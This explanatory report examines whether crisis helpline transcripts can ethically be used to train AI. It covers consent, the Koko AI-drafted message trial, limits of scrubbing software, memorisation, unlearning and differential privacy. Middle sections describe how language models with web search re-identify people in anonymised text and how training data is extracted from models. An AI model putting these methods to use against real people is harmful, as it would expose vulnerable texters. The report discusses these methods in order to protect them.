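An automated responder is the hardest case because the next person really would be in crisis. If volunteers are scarce and the software helps, refusing to build it could also lead to deaths. But that benefit is uncertain without evidence that the software helps, and texters would certainly lose control over their transcripts. Some would also strongly object to their words being used to train a replacement for volunteers. A developer can pay people to write practice conversations, or use transcripts from texters who have explicitly agreed.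 Until somebody shows that these sources are inadequate, "helping the next person" isn't enough reason to use other texters' transcripts without asking.

### Children, volunteers and people who are only mentioned

Consent is harder when the texter is a child, and parental permission can't fix this. Crisis Text Line states that, as a nonprofit, it is exempt from the US law on children's online privacy, and it encourages users and their parents to review its policy. But a child texting about a violent father can't safely show him the policy. Requiring a parent's signature before a child could get help would keep away some of those who need it most. It is better to protect children by limiting what happens to their words afterwards.

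Kids Help Phone's *Privacy and Confidentiality Policy* (2025) sets a higher standard on paper. Consent must be clear, free and informed, and the organisation must request it for each purpose in simple language. Anyone aged 14 or over can give it. For younger children, Kids Help Phone may collect information when this is clearly for the child's benefit, such as when it needs the information to provide a service. Training a model that might help other children later is hard to justify under that rule.

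Yet the same policy treats using the service as consent to all its data rules. Those rules let Kids Help Phone share row-level data, meaning individual records rather than totals, with research partners. So even a helpline that describes consent well can assume that anyone who gets in touch has agreed.

Ethics boards do approve research on children's conversations. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, the study of the SafeUT service in Utah and neighbouring states, had ethics approval to include clients of any age. A tool that spots suicide risk in a service for young people would be worse if it learned only from adults. This is a good reason to include children in that study, with ethics review, but it doesn't justify using their transcripts in general.

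Volunteers are better placed to decide than people in crisis because they can read the terms calmly before they join. Under its volunteer terms, dated 17 April 2026, Crisis Text Line requires their consent as a condition of volunteering and keeps the data it collects from them indefinitely. Volunteers can't have transcripts deleted, but if they ask the organisation to delete their own data, it will make reasonable efforts to de-identify their side of the conversations.

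Reierson and Trujillo disagree about whether earlier volunteers consented. Reierson asked Crisis Text Line's legal department in July 2022 and got no answer. He then saw terms dated October 2022, which he believes were the first specifically for volunteers and which applied only to the future. Trujillo replies that volunteers had always accepted the general policy, which disclosed that anonymised data was shared with researchers, and she dates the shorter volunteer policy to 2021. Even if she is right, agreeing to research is different from agreeing to train a replacement. A developer building an automated responder would want the model to imitate the volunteer's half of the transcript, so volunteers have a particular interest in being asked for consent.

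People who appear only in someone else's transcript have no say in how it is used. Leah put her sister's number in the safety plan, and she might also have written that the sister's boyfriend hits her. Removing the number would leave that account in the transcript. The sister never contacted the helpline, received no link and has no reason to send DELETE. A helpline can't ask everyone a texter mentions for consent, and asking would reveal that the texter had sought help. It can instead remove or alter detailed passages about other people before training, because a model rarely needs the real facts of a family's life.

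### What helpline users say

The best survey evidence comes from Australia and is now old. Between October 2019 and June 2020, Ma, O'Riordan and colleagues surveyed 1,300 adults from the general public and 553 who had contacted Lifeline, the national crisis service (*Consumer Perspectives on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology and Automation*, 2022). They asked how far people would support Lifeline collecting information about individual users through automation, such as AI that measures a caller's distress, to tailor the service.

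About a third of respondents did not support it and about a fifth did. Roughly half said they would be less likely to use Lifeline if it introduced such technology. The odds of objecting were around one and a half times as high for people aged 35 or over as for younger adults, but the survey found no clear difference by gender, language or previous use of Lifeline.

The reasons people gave matter more than the percentages. The survey question began with a statement that a real person always answers and that technology might help counsellors provide a better service. Even so, the most common objection was that people wanted to talk to a human, not a robot, which came up 433 times among 595 members of the public who gave reasons and 126 times among 200 help-seekers. Many had apparently imagined software replacing the counsellor. If adults answering a survey can misunderstand a short explanation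 this badly, a frightened teenager is unlikely to understand a linked policy any better.

Privacy came a distant second. Some respondents worried about leaks, or that an alert would bring the police when they only wanted someone to listen. One help-seeker, a 30-year-old woman, wrote that "I like to be in control of the information I give out". She added that she couldn't support the idea without knowing what Lifeline would collect and what it would do with it, which is almost exactly what the disclosure condition requires.

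Ma and colleagues didn't ask people whether they would let a helpline train a model on their old transcripts, so these figures don't show how many would. They surveyed no children, and they finished before ChatGPT made it common to talk to software. Attitudes may have changed in either direction since then.

Newer research hasn't filled the gap. Crawford, Earle and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Applications of AI in the Crisis Line Sector*, describe a review in progress, with 3,380 records to screen and results due by winter 2027. They still cite the Australian survey for the fear that AI will replace human contact. They expect the review may find very few studies of how crisis lines handle informed consent in practice.

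### Better ways of asking, and what they cost

The simplest change would be to ask for consent after the conversation, when the texter is usually calmer and can refuse without losing the help she came for. But she might say yes out of gratitude, or because she thinks the volunteer will see her answer. The organisation should therefore ask her itself, after the volunteer has left, and treat no reply as a refusal.

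Asking about each purpose separately would tell the helpline far more. Leah might agree to counsellor training and university research, but refuse a commercial product or a chatbot. The helpline would have to attach her answers to the transcript and make every later user respect them, which takes money and engineering. Too many questions could also overwhelm her. *Ethical Imperatives for Working With Diverse Populations in Digital Research* describes a general dilemma with individual consent, in which researchers can explain too little or overwhelm people with information they can't follow. Two or three plain questions at the end of a chat are probably the limit.

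Another option is deferred consent, which researchers in emergency medicine sometimes use. They enrol a patient who can't make a decision and ask later whether they may keep using the data. A helpline could keep a transcript out of all secondary use for a month and then ask. It wouldn't need the full emergency exception, since no patient's treatment depends on training a model that night. Crisis Text Line already sometimes asks permission to follow up after a conversation, so the idea is plausible. The danger is that a parent or violent partner may see the message on the person's phone. Some people will have changed their number or died, and treating their silence as agreement would again mean using transcripts without valid consent.

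All of these designs would skew the data. About 13% of Crisis Text Line's conversations lead to a completed survey. If a consent question had the same response rate and everyone who answered said yes, the 1.5 million conversations of 2025 would yield about 195,000 transcripts. That is plenty for many kinds of training, but the missing conversations would not be a random selection.

Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 conversations end calmly and 100 break off with the texter angry or in danger. If 20% of the calm texters consent and only 5% of the others do, the helpline gets 180 calm conversations and 5 that broke off. The share that broke off falls from 10% to under 3%. These numbers are invented, but a drop is plausible because somebody who has stopped replying won't answer a request for consent either. A model trained on that collection would have few examples of the conversations in which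 a mistake matters most.

Ma and colleagues' sample was skewed, which gives some idea of who answers when asked. They discarded 725 of 1,278 online responses because people had left too much blank or had never contacted Lifeline. Of the remaining help-seekers who gave their gender, 74% were women. A helpline could measure its own skew fairly easily by comparing the issue tags that volunteers assigned to people who consented with those assigned to everyone else. It could then give rare types of conversation more weight, or pay people with experience of them to help write examples. Neither would fully replace the missing transcripts.

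Panels of former users can help with decisions that individual consent doesn't cover. Lifeline's Lived Experience Advisory Group helped to develop the questions in the Australian survey. A panel can't consent on Leah's behalf, but it could tell a helpline that a simulated suicidal child is acceptable for training volunteers but not in a sales demonstration. The helpline would have to pay the panel's members, support those who found the work distressing, and sometimes accept a refusal that cost it money. Panels also tend to attract people who are well enough to attend and who care about the service, so their membership is skewed too.

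Herington, Li and Pisani (2024) argue in *Expanding the Role of Justice in Secondary Research Using Digital Psychological Data* that removing identifiers leaves a range of ethical risks unaddressed. Pisani was also lead author of the Crisis Text Line paper that Reierson criticised. Eysenbach lists six further criteria from the 2024 article. The table compares these criteria with Crisis Text Line's research pilot and its 2026 policy.

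| Added criterion | How Crisis Text Line's arrangements compare |
|---|---|
| Create socially valuable knowledge | The pilot's reviewers judged each project's value to texters; the 2026 policy allows sharing for any reason |
| Share benefits and burdens fairly | The policy says research may benefit people in crisis, with no similar aim for other sharing |
| Be open about data use | The policy lists kinds of recipient, such as researchers and partners, without naming them |
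| Let people withdraw their data | DELETE works until the organisation has shared a de-identified copy |
| Give those affected a say in the research | The pilot's ethics committee came from universities and the technology sector |
| Report results responsibly | Pilot staff checked manuscripts for privacy breaches and for stigma against marginalised groups |

The research pilot meets these criteria reasonably well, but the general permission to share data does not. Because the criteria don't require individual consent, they suit old archives whose texters the helpline can no longer reach. For new conversations, they work better if the helpline also asks texters for consent.

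### Consent to an answer from a machine

A machine may also answer a person in crisis, or help someone else answer. This requires separate consent before the conversation starts, because a texter can't refuse a reply they have already read. It went badly at Koko, a peer support platform that tried AI-drafted messages in October 2022 and announced the results in January 2023.

On Koko, people describe a problem anonymously and other users write back. During the trial, the person replying could ask GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, for a draft, and then edit, send or reject it. The trial involved about 4,000 people and 30,000 messages, according to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*. Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, said that recipients rated the assisted messages significantly higher than those written by humans alone, and that response times fell by half. Koko nevertheless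 ended the trial after a few days.

Morris first said on Twitter that the approach failed "once people learned" that a machine had helped write the messages. Readers were furious because they took this to mean that Koko had deceived its users. Morris then told Gizmodo that "people" meant himself and his team, who had found the messages sterile. He said users had known all along, because Koko explained the feature when they signed up and labelled each assisted message as "written in collaboration with Koko Bot".

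If that is right, the trial was much less deceptive than it first appeared. The labels would also make the high ratings more impressive, since people gave them knowing that a machine had helped. But a label discloses the machine's role only after the message arrives, and someone in crisis may have forgotten an explanation they read at sign-up. Edwards, in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*, also found that the introduction to Koko's server promised to connect users with "real people who truly get you", which a person could reasonably have relied on.

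No ethics board had approved the trial. Morris argued that it would be exempt from consent requirements because he didn't plan to publish the results. Whatever the legal position, this is a poor ethical argument, because an unsuitable reply would hurt the person reading it just as much whether or not he published. The psychiatrist John Torous told Gizmodo that anyone testing technology outside the normal standard of care should "overly disclose" what they are doing, particularly to people seeking urgent or peer support. Morris later said that Koko's clinical advisers would discuss board approval for future work.

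After the trial, Koko offered people an explicit choice about AI involvement, and most chose a purely human exchange, according to National Geographic. The publicity may have put some of them off. Still, Koko learned only by asking that high ratings during the trial had not meant users wanted the feature.

To make the choice fair, a service would tell the person in the first message whether a human or a machine will write the replies, and offer a human without a penalty such as a longer wait. Offering a human on those terms is expensive. If the human queue takes an hour and the machine answers at once, somebody in danger may pick the machine because they can't wait, which again makes it doubtful that the choice is voluntary.

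A helpline can't honestly offer a human-only conversation unless it knows whether its volunteers are using AI. Neville (2025), in *When Help Isn't Fully Human*, interviewed Crisis Text Line volunteers who used ChatGPT on their own initiative to proofread messages or look for advice. One copied parts of real conversations into it to get suggestions for replies. A texter in such a conversation can't choose whether a machine shapes the replies or whether her words go to another company. Neville points out that telling people about AI can reduce their trust, but hiding it can do more damage if they find out. A simpler option is for the helpline to forbid volunteers from using chatbots without approval, and to provide an approved tool if they need one.

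## Do anonymisation and deletion protect the people in the transcripts?

Anonymisation and deletion protect people only in part. Because few texters make an informed choice about how their words are later used, their privacy depends mostly on how helplines treat the transcripts. Good software removes most names and phone numbers, so a casual reader won't learn who a texter is. This gives less protection against someone who knows the texter or can search the web for the events she describes. Deletion works on the helpline's own records, but often fails for copies already shared elsewhere and for models already trained on the transcripts.

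### How scrubbing software works

Suppose Leah had typed "grace says i can stay at hers in millbrook, her number is 555 0142". Scrubbing software usually checks a message like this in several ways.

Pattern rules catch the phone number, because phone numbers, dates and email addresses have predictable formats. Lists of names and places catch Grace and Millbrook. But a list of first names also includes Hope, Will and May, so the software may delete "hope" from "I have no hope". A detector trained on documents with hand-marked identifiers uses the surrounding words to decide whether "grace" is a person's name. A general language model can read the passage and pick out details that point to a particular person, including nicknames that the name lists don't contain.

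*A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) describes a free tool that removes everything any of its detectors flags. If one detector crashes, the tool returns nothing, because a half-cleaned document might look safe. In development tests on hospital nursing notes, patterns alone found 26% of identifiers, the trained detector 87% and the language model 96%.

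The software then replaces each identifier it finds with a label such as "[NAME]" or an invented detail, so that Grace, for example, becomes Emma throughout. Invented details make it harder for a reader to spot a real name the software missed. But they also make it harder for the helpline's own checkers, and *TIDE 2.0* (2026) notes that missed identifiers are harder to find among plausible replacements than among redaction marks.

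Helplines describe only briefly how they remove identifying details from transcripts. Shout checked its conversations against a curated word list before researchers saw them, according to *Listening to Mental Health Crisis Needs at Scale*. Crisis Text Line mentions phrase libraries and "targeted detectors", and Kids Help Phone has said its tool meets ISO 27559, an international standard for de-identification. Neither Crisis Text Line's statement nor Kids Help Phone's includes an error rate.

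Conversations are also harder to anonymise than medical records. Roller, Czehmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *DialogPII* that the usual lists of identifiers were designed for formal documents, while people in conversation speak in fragments and disclose things spontaneously. Their list has 19 categories, including family relationships, jobs and product names. Identifiers are even harder to find when a frightened teenager types without capitals and misspells her sister's name.

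### How many identifiers slip through

Suppose each conversation contains five identifiers and the software has a 99% chance of finding each one. It would find all five in about 95.1% of conversations (0.99^5) and miss at least one in the other 4.9%. In a collection of 750,000 conversations, roughly the size of the one Kids Help Phone is using for its simulator, about 37,000 would still contain at least one identifier. If the software had a 95% chance of finding each identifier, that would rise to 22.6%, or about 170,000 conversations.

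The five identifiers and the independence of misses are both assumptions. Misses probably cluster, because software that fails to recognise an odd nickname once will tend to miss it every time. That would leave fewer conversations with leaks, but more leaks in each. Most leaks also identify nobody. "James" on its own reveals very little, but a surname next to the name of a school may be enough to identify someone.

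The best published tests come from hospitals, and both of those percentages are realistic for good tools. Burkin's most cautious setting found 98.9% of 889 identifiers in nursing notes and 95.3% of about 29,000 in discharge summaries, but nearly half of the passages it removed from the nursing notes were not identifiers. A more selective setting removed far fewer passages by mistake but found only 96.5% of identifiers.

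Other tools do much worse on unfamiliar text. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) tested several tools on 100 notes about children with cancer. One purpose-built tool found 80.1% of the identifiers. Another found 75.9% with its usual lookup of patients' real details switched off. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general language model from Anthropic, found 96.0%.

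The identifiers that the language model missed often required local knowledge to recognise, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital. When Palacios and colleagues told it which kinds of local identifier to look for, it caught 48 of the 61 it had missed. A hospital can write that instruction because it knows its own abbreviations, but a national helpline would need to know the slang for schools and neighbourhoods across the country.

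Human annotators also miss identifiers. The models flagged 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and an expert who reviewed 49 of them found that all were real identifiers. A tool's score therefore depends partly on how carefully people annotated the test data.

A tool can also score well on average and still miss many identifying details of one kind. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) reports that, in a test on Dutch-language hospital notes, the best system found every patient's name but only 73% of professions. Two tools built for more general use found no professions. The test included only 31 professions, but a texter's job can identify her.

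Removing identifying details can also damage the data. In *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, which covers 3,650 British hospital records, the best commercial service came close to clinicians' accuracy, but smaller language models often deleted too much or invented text. Invented text in a crisis transcript would become a false example for any model trained on it. Even correct deletions can cause problems. *Psy-Insight* (2025), which presents a collection of counselling dialogues, found that masking names made its fine-tuned model worse, and used pronouns and common names instead.

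### Why a story can identify someone without a name

Even after perfect scrubbing, Leah's transcript might still reveal that her family moved in the middle of the school year because her father's factory closed, and that she gave up competitive diving after an injury. Suppose her county has 400 seventeen-year-old girls. If 20 of them arrived in the past year, 4 of those after a parent lost a job, and only one of those 4 used to dive, the transcript can only be about her. A classmate would recognise her from the details alone.

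*What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (Ford, Pillinger and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of details that could help re-identify someone, such as living on the fourteenth floor of a council block with a broken lift, or leaving prison on a particular date. Researchers call these indirect identifiers. The risk is higher when a dataset holds several records from one person, and many people text a helpline more than once.

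Estimates of how common indirect identifiers are depend heavily on what people look for. Baroud, Raithel and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond De-Identification*, looked for details that a patient's relatives, acquaintances or medical staff might recognise, and marked 6,199 in 100 hospital discharge summaries, or about 62 in each. The audit in *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* found 7 possible indirect identifiers in 500 psychiatric records. The documents differ, but hardly enough to explain a gap of several thousandfold per document. A helpline that reports a clean audit should therefore publish the instructions it gave its auditors.

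Local news stories can reveal whose record is whose in anonymised data. Palacios and colleagues cite an earlier study of Washington State hospital data that had no patient names or addresses. The study used news stories about 81 people to identify the records of 35 of them. A texter who describes last night's car crash or a death at her school could be identified in the same way.

### What language models changed

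Matching a story to a person used to take a skilled investigator hours, and that effort protected most people. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tested whether this protection still held, using interviews that Anthropic had published after removing some details. Of 125 interviews with scientists, 24 mentioned published work. A language model with web search linked six of these 24 interviews to specific publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

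Li reported the problem to Anthropic, which replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". A helpline could not give that answer, because texters have usually agreed to sharing only if the data is anonymous.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each person's posts, removed names, links and usernames, and gave the result to a model that could search the web. The model correctly named 226 people (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

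Another experiment linked two sets of posts by the same Reddit user, using only the films discussed in each. At a threshold where 90% of matches were correct, it linked 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A forty-minute crisis conversation also contains many small details that together could help identify someone.

These percentages don't apply directly to helplines. The Hacker News users had chosen to reveal who they were, which probably made them easier to find, and scientists have publications that can be searched. A stranger trying to identify Leah would have less to search for. But her mother, her former boyfriend or a teacher already knows things about her that aren't online, and neither experiment tested whether people like them could recognise someone. For many texters, being recognised by someone they know is worse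 than being identified by a stranger.

In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) tried to defend against re-identification attacks. They started with 53 interviews whose speakers an attack had already identified. After they scrubbed the interviews with Presidio, a widely used Microsoft tool, between 26 and 40 remained identifiable, depending on which model made the attempt. The test covered only the hardest cases, so these results don't give a failure rate for all text. Still, people rely on Presidio for sensitive conversations, and *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026) describes using it on recorded therapy sessions.

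In the researchers' own method, one model works out what a reader could infer about the speaker and rewrites the revealing passages until it can infer no more. The method then drafts several replacements for those passages and chooses the safest. This left between 0 and 7 of the 53 identifiable, but the rewritten interviews kept only 72% to 76% of the information the researchers had set out to preserve.

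### What a trained model can remember

Fine-tuning makes each next word in the training examples a little more likely. The model mostly learns general habits, such as how counsellors respond to somebody who feels hopeless. But training can also store a passage itself, which is called memorisation, when the passage appears many times or is so unusual that general habits don't help to predict it. Memorising a helpline's standard greeting is harmless. Leah's account of the diving accident could be memorised because it is unusual, and the risk is greater if she repeats it in six conversations.

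Researchers look for memorised text in two main ways. One is an extraction test, in which they give the model the start of a passage, or let it write freely thousands of times, and compare the output with the training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) recovered hundreds of passages from OpenAI's GPT-2 this way, including names, phone numbers and chat conversations. Some of these had appeared in only one training document.

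A membership test is a way to find out whether a passage was in a model's training data. The tester compares how well the model predicts the passage with how well a similar model does after training without it. If the first model does much better, that suggests it was trained on the passage. The tester must already have the passage, so they may learn nothing new from its words. But if the model was trained only on crisis-line transcripts, a match reveals that the writer contacted a crisis line.

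Fine-tuned models also leak personal details from their training data. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) extracted such details from versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned on legal, health care and email text. In *An Empirical Analysis of Memorization in Fine-tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues (2022) found that adjusting only the model's final layer made it most vulnerable, while training small add-on modules seemed safer. Both studies used models far smaller than today's, so their leakage rates are a poor guide to a new system.

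A helpline can test how much its own model memorises by planting invented sentences in the training data, some once and some ten times, and then trying to extract them. Scrubbing names from the transcripts helps because the model can't repeat a name that isn't in its training data, but it can still repeat the story a person told.

### What a DELETE request can reach

Suppose Leah texts a helpline in March. The helpline shares a de-identified copy of her transcript with a partner in May, and the partner trains a model on it in June. When she texts DELETE in September, her words or their effects may be in five places.

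| Where her words are | Can anyone find them? | Can anyone remove them? |
|---|---|---|
| The helpline's main records | Yes, through her phone number | Yes |
| A de-identified copy with a code that the helpline can trace to her | Yes, while the helpline keeps the key | Yes |
| A de-identified copy with no such code | Only by searching for the text itself | Not reliably |
| A partner's downloaded copy | Only if the partner looks | Only if the partner cooperates |
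| A trained model | No, because their influence is spread across its numbers | By retraining without them; otherwise only approximately |

Deletion and anonymisation conflict because the helpline can't honour Leah's request without knowing which transcript is hers, and somebody could use that link to identify her. The best compromise is for the helpline to label each transcript it shares with a random code and keep the key that links codes to people. It can then tell partners which codes to delete without saying whose they are.

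To reliably remove Leah's transcript from the model, the developer has to go back to the general model and repeat the fine-tuning without it. This is far cheaper than building a language model from scratch, so a helpline could collect requests and retrain every few months. But it would have to keep the rest of the training data to do this, and retraining doesn't change copies of the old model that other people have downloaded.

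Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of deleted transcripts without retraining the whole model. One method divides the transcripts among several smaller models and combines their answers, so deleting a transcript means retraining only one of them. This reduces accuracy because each model learns from fewer conversations. Another method adjusts the trained model until it predicts the deleted passages badly, with the aim of leaving its other abilities intact.

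The second approach can hide text without removing it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested models after unlearning and then compressed them, a routine step that makes models cheaper to run. With unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before compression and 83% after. Checking is also awkward, because a developer needs to keep a copy of Leah's transcript to test whether the model has forgotten it. A regulator can order a company to destroy a model, but a texter can't make that happen by sending a codeword.

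### Keeping the transcripts in one place

Because scrubbing and deletion are both incomplete, it matters who can access the data. In Crisis Text Line's research enclave, each team had up to a year's access through a remote computer with copying and exporting disabled, and saw only the data its project needed. Staff checked results before releasing them. Pisani and colleagues put the cost of the pilot at about $900,000, or $45,000 for each of the 20 accepted projects. The first teams waited around nine months for access, and many researchers ended up doing their analysis at weekends. Crisis Text Line replaced the scheme with on-site fellowships and a few long-term partners, which was cheaper but let fewer people study the data.

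Ford and colleagues make the best case for enclaves. They multiply the chance that software misses an identifier by the chance that somebody recognises it as real, and then by the chance that an attacker gets into the enclave. The result is close to zero. They also know of no patient in Britain who has been harmed by shared health data. One of them works for Akrivia Health, a company that runs such an enclave, though this doesn't make the reasoning wrong. A bigger weakness is that the calculation starts with a missed identifier, so it leaves out people whose life stories identify them even when the software misses nothing. Harm can also go unnoticed, because somebody recognised in a dataset by a relative might never find out.

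Enclaves were also designed for researchers who leave with a table of results. A team that trains a model in an enclave and takes it away may also be taking transcript passages that the model has memorised. The helpline should test the model for leaks before releasing it, or keep it in the enclave and let people use it there.

A helpline can also process transcripts on its own machines. Researchers in Lebanon received only redacted text from a helpline that kept its recordings on site. *Prevalence of Cognitive Distortion Markers in a Suicide Prevention Chat Service* reports that the Dutch suicide prevention service 113 stored its raw chats in its own protected environment. Local processing no longer needs a data centre. Burkin's tool ran on a single workstation, and its language model took about 0.4 seconds per nursing note. At that speed, 750,000 documents would take about three and a half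 days, though helpline conversations are usually longer than nursing notes. The helpline still needs skilled staff and can only use models that fit its hardware.

The German youth helpline krisenchat went further and destroyed most of the text before researchers saw it. *Predicting recurrent chat contact in a psychological intervention for the youth* (Hornstein, Scharfenberger and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. The organisation replaced names and cities with labels and cut words back to their stems. It also shuffled each side of the conversation into random order and deleted any word that appeared in fewer than five chats, so nobody could read Leah's story in what was left.

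The researchers used the text left after anonymisation from 18,871 first conversations to predict who would contact the service again. Their model scored 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In development, a model using the text scored 0.67, clearly better than the 0.57 scored by a simpler model that used only the length and time of the chat. Very strong anonymisation can therefore leave enough information for a modest prediction, but it rules out anything that depends on word order, including a model that writes replies.

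### Adding noise, and inventing conversations

Differential privacy is the only one of these protections that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Take two collections of transcripts, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains Leah's conversation. A randomised training method M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. In words, adding or removing her conversation can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a very small allowance, δ. The number ε, epsilon, sets the strength of the promise, and smaller is safer. In practice, developers limit how far any one conversation can change the model during training and then add random noise to the changes.

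Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50% chance that Leah's conversation was in the training data. Ignoring δ, an ε of 0.1 means that nothing they do with the model can justify raising that estimate above about 52%. The limit rises to 73% with an ε of 1 and 99.97% with an ε of 8. An ε of 8 therefore guarantees almost no protection, although real attacks may achieve much less than the limit allows. A helpline that advertises "differential privacy" without giving its ε tells people very little about how well they are protected.

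Anyone reporting a differential privacy guarantee also needs to specify what it protects. If the guarantee covers one conversation and Leah has ten, the ε for all of them together can be ten times as large. A guarantee that covers single sentences is weaker still, and Lukas and colleagues found that models trained with sentence-level protection still leaked about 3% of personal details. The added noise also makes the model less useful because it obscures whatever appears in only a few conversations, so the model learns rare emergencies much less well than common problems.

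Some methods add the noise to the text itself by randomly replacing words. Li and colleagues tested one with an ε of between 10 and 140 for every word. Even an ε of 10 allows a factor of about 22,000 per word, so the formal privacy guarantee is weak. They warn that stronger noise often makes long interviews incoherent.

The remaining option is to train on invented conversations. A model can generate them from a general description, and Roller and colleagues used one this way to produce their therapy sessions and emergency calls. This exposes no texter, but the researchers had to correct dialogues by hand because names, places and whole patterns of conversation kept recurring. A counsellor-training tool built on such material could keep preparing volunteers for the same few callers.

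Developers can get more variety by having a model rewrite real transcripts, or by fine-tuning it on them and asking for new ones. Transcripts produced either way can carry traces of the originals. In *Anonpsy*, Lim and Kim (2026) had a language model rewrite published psychiatric case histories, changing places, relationships and distinctive events while keeping the diagnosis. Five psychiatrists compared ten rewrites with the originals and rated, from 1 to 5, the risk that a knowledgeable insider could identify the patient. The average was 2.80, and a score of 3 meant that such a person plausibly could.

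Lim and Kim's own method turns the history into a diagram of symptoms, events and dates, changes the identifying details, and writes a new history from the diagram. Its average risk was 1.54, and in a separate test psychiatrists made diagnoses from the new histories about as well as from the originals. One case still worried two of the psychiatrists because the patient had a rare diagnosis, which the method keeps by design. Crisis transcripts pose the same problem, because the unusual fact that makes a conversation useful for training may also identify the person.

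## How are models trained on helpline transcripts?

What a model learns from a transcript depends on what its developers train it to predict. Helplines and their research partners have published the most detail about classifiers, models that assign labels.

| Tool | What it reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Usually a whole conversation | A label, such as "suicide" or "high risk" |
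| Simulated caller | The conversation so far | The help-seeker's next message |
| Automated responder | The conversation so far | The counsellor's next message |

Some tools involve no training on transcripts. Their developers instead give a general language model written instructions, called a prompt, along with the conversation it should work on.

### Tagging the issues in a conversation

After each text conversation, Kids Help Phone's volunteers choose one or more of 19 issue tags. FAIIR (Frontline Assistant: Issue Identification and Recommendation) is a classifier that suggests those tags. Obadinma, Lachana and colleagues (2024) built it using 703,975 de-identified conversations from between January 2018 and February 2023.

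The FAIIR team started with Longformer, a language model designed for long documents. They first adapted it to the way young people text by hiding 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each conversation and training it to predict them, which requires no labels. Then they trained it on 422,385 conversations that volunteers had tagged. For each tag, the model outputs a probability p. The penalty is −log p if the volunteer chose that tag and −log(1 − p) if not, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. FAIIR combines three models trained this way. For two of them, the team used conversations with rare tags more often in training, because "anxiety/stress" appeared in more than 244,000 conversations and "prank" in only 2,800.

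The team's main result was a score of 94% on 140,795 conversations that the models had not seen. This means that if you take one conversation with a given tag and one without it, FAIIR will rank the first higher for that tag about 94% of the time, averaged over the tags. The score isn't the share of conversations that FAIIR tags correctly. FAIIR reproduced the volunteer's exact set of tags in only 25% of conversations.

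FAIIR's usefulness depends on the confidence threshold for suggesting a tag. At a threshold of 0.25, FAIIR flagged 87% of the conversations that volunteers had tagged as being about suicide, and 63% of its suicide flags matched a volunteer's tag. At 0.5, 75% of its suicide flags matched, but it flagged only 73% of the tagged conversations. The researchers chose the lower threshold because they preferred irrelevant tags to missed ones. At that threshold, flags for rarer problems matched less often, with only a third of physical abuse flags matching a volunteer's tag.

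Twelve of the helpline's crisis responders then reviewed 40 difficult conversations. Six people read each one, three of them without seeing FAIIR's suggestions. Overall agreement with FAIIR was 90.9%, and FAIIR's tags matched the reviewers' judgements better than the original volunteers' tags did. But the researchers had deliberately included conversations where FAIIR's tag differed from the volunteer's and the model's confidence was high. Some of those volunteers' tags were probably mistakes, so the comparison favours FAIIR.

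In a silent trial, the team ran FAIIR on 84,832 newer conversations from 2023, and its average scores fell by at most about two percentage points. The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute that helped build the tool, still listed using FAIIR in frontline work as a future step in *Transforming Youth Mental Health Support* (2025).

Shout, a British text line, has a model that estimates a texter's suicide risk, age group and other characteristics, and whether the conversation helped. The model grew out of Cahn's master's project with Shout, described in *DeepHelp* (2021). The best version, ToBERT, processes a conversation in pieces and combines the results with a second network. Only around 20% of texters complete Shout's survey, so the researchers used those answers as labels and had the model estimate everyone else's.

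The predictions could give Shout a fuller picture of who uses the service. However, a model trained only on texters who gave their age may estimate the age of someone who chose not to. In the Imperial College London article *Can artificial intelligence improve mental health support services?*, Ralton calls the predictions accurate but gives no scores. She describes the project as a proof of concept that needs further funding before Shout can use it.

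### Judging risk from recorded calls

Phone helplines have to transcribe their calls before a model can be trained on them. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026) worked with Embrace, which runs Lebanon's only suicide prevention helpline. The helpline's on-site software transcribed the calls with settings adapted to Levantine Arabic, the callers' dialect.

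The labels came from the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a questionnaire that operators complete during the call. Five of its items cover suicidal thoughts in order of severity: a wish to be dead, general thoughts of suicide, thoughts of a method, some intent to act, and a specific plan with intent. The researchers labelled a caller "at risk" if either of the first two was present and "high risk" if any of the last three was. They started with 987 transcripts of calls lasting five to ten minutes, but only 545 matched an operator's record. Removing calls with missing or conflicting information left 383.

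Each training example consisted of a yes-or-no question about risk, the full transcript and a one-word answer. The training penalty was −log p(correct answer | question, transcript). For a high-risk call, the penalty would be 1.61 if the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.2, and 0.11 if it gave "yes" a probability of 0.9. The penalty did not depend on how well the model predicted the conversation itself, so the model got no direct training in how to talk like an operator or a caller.

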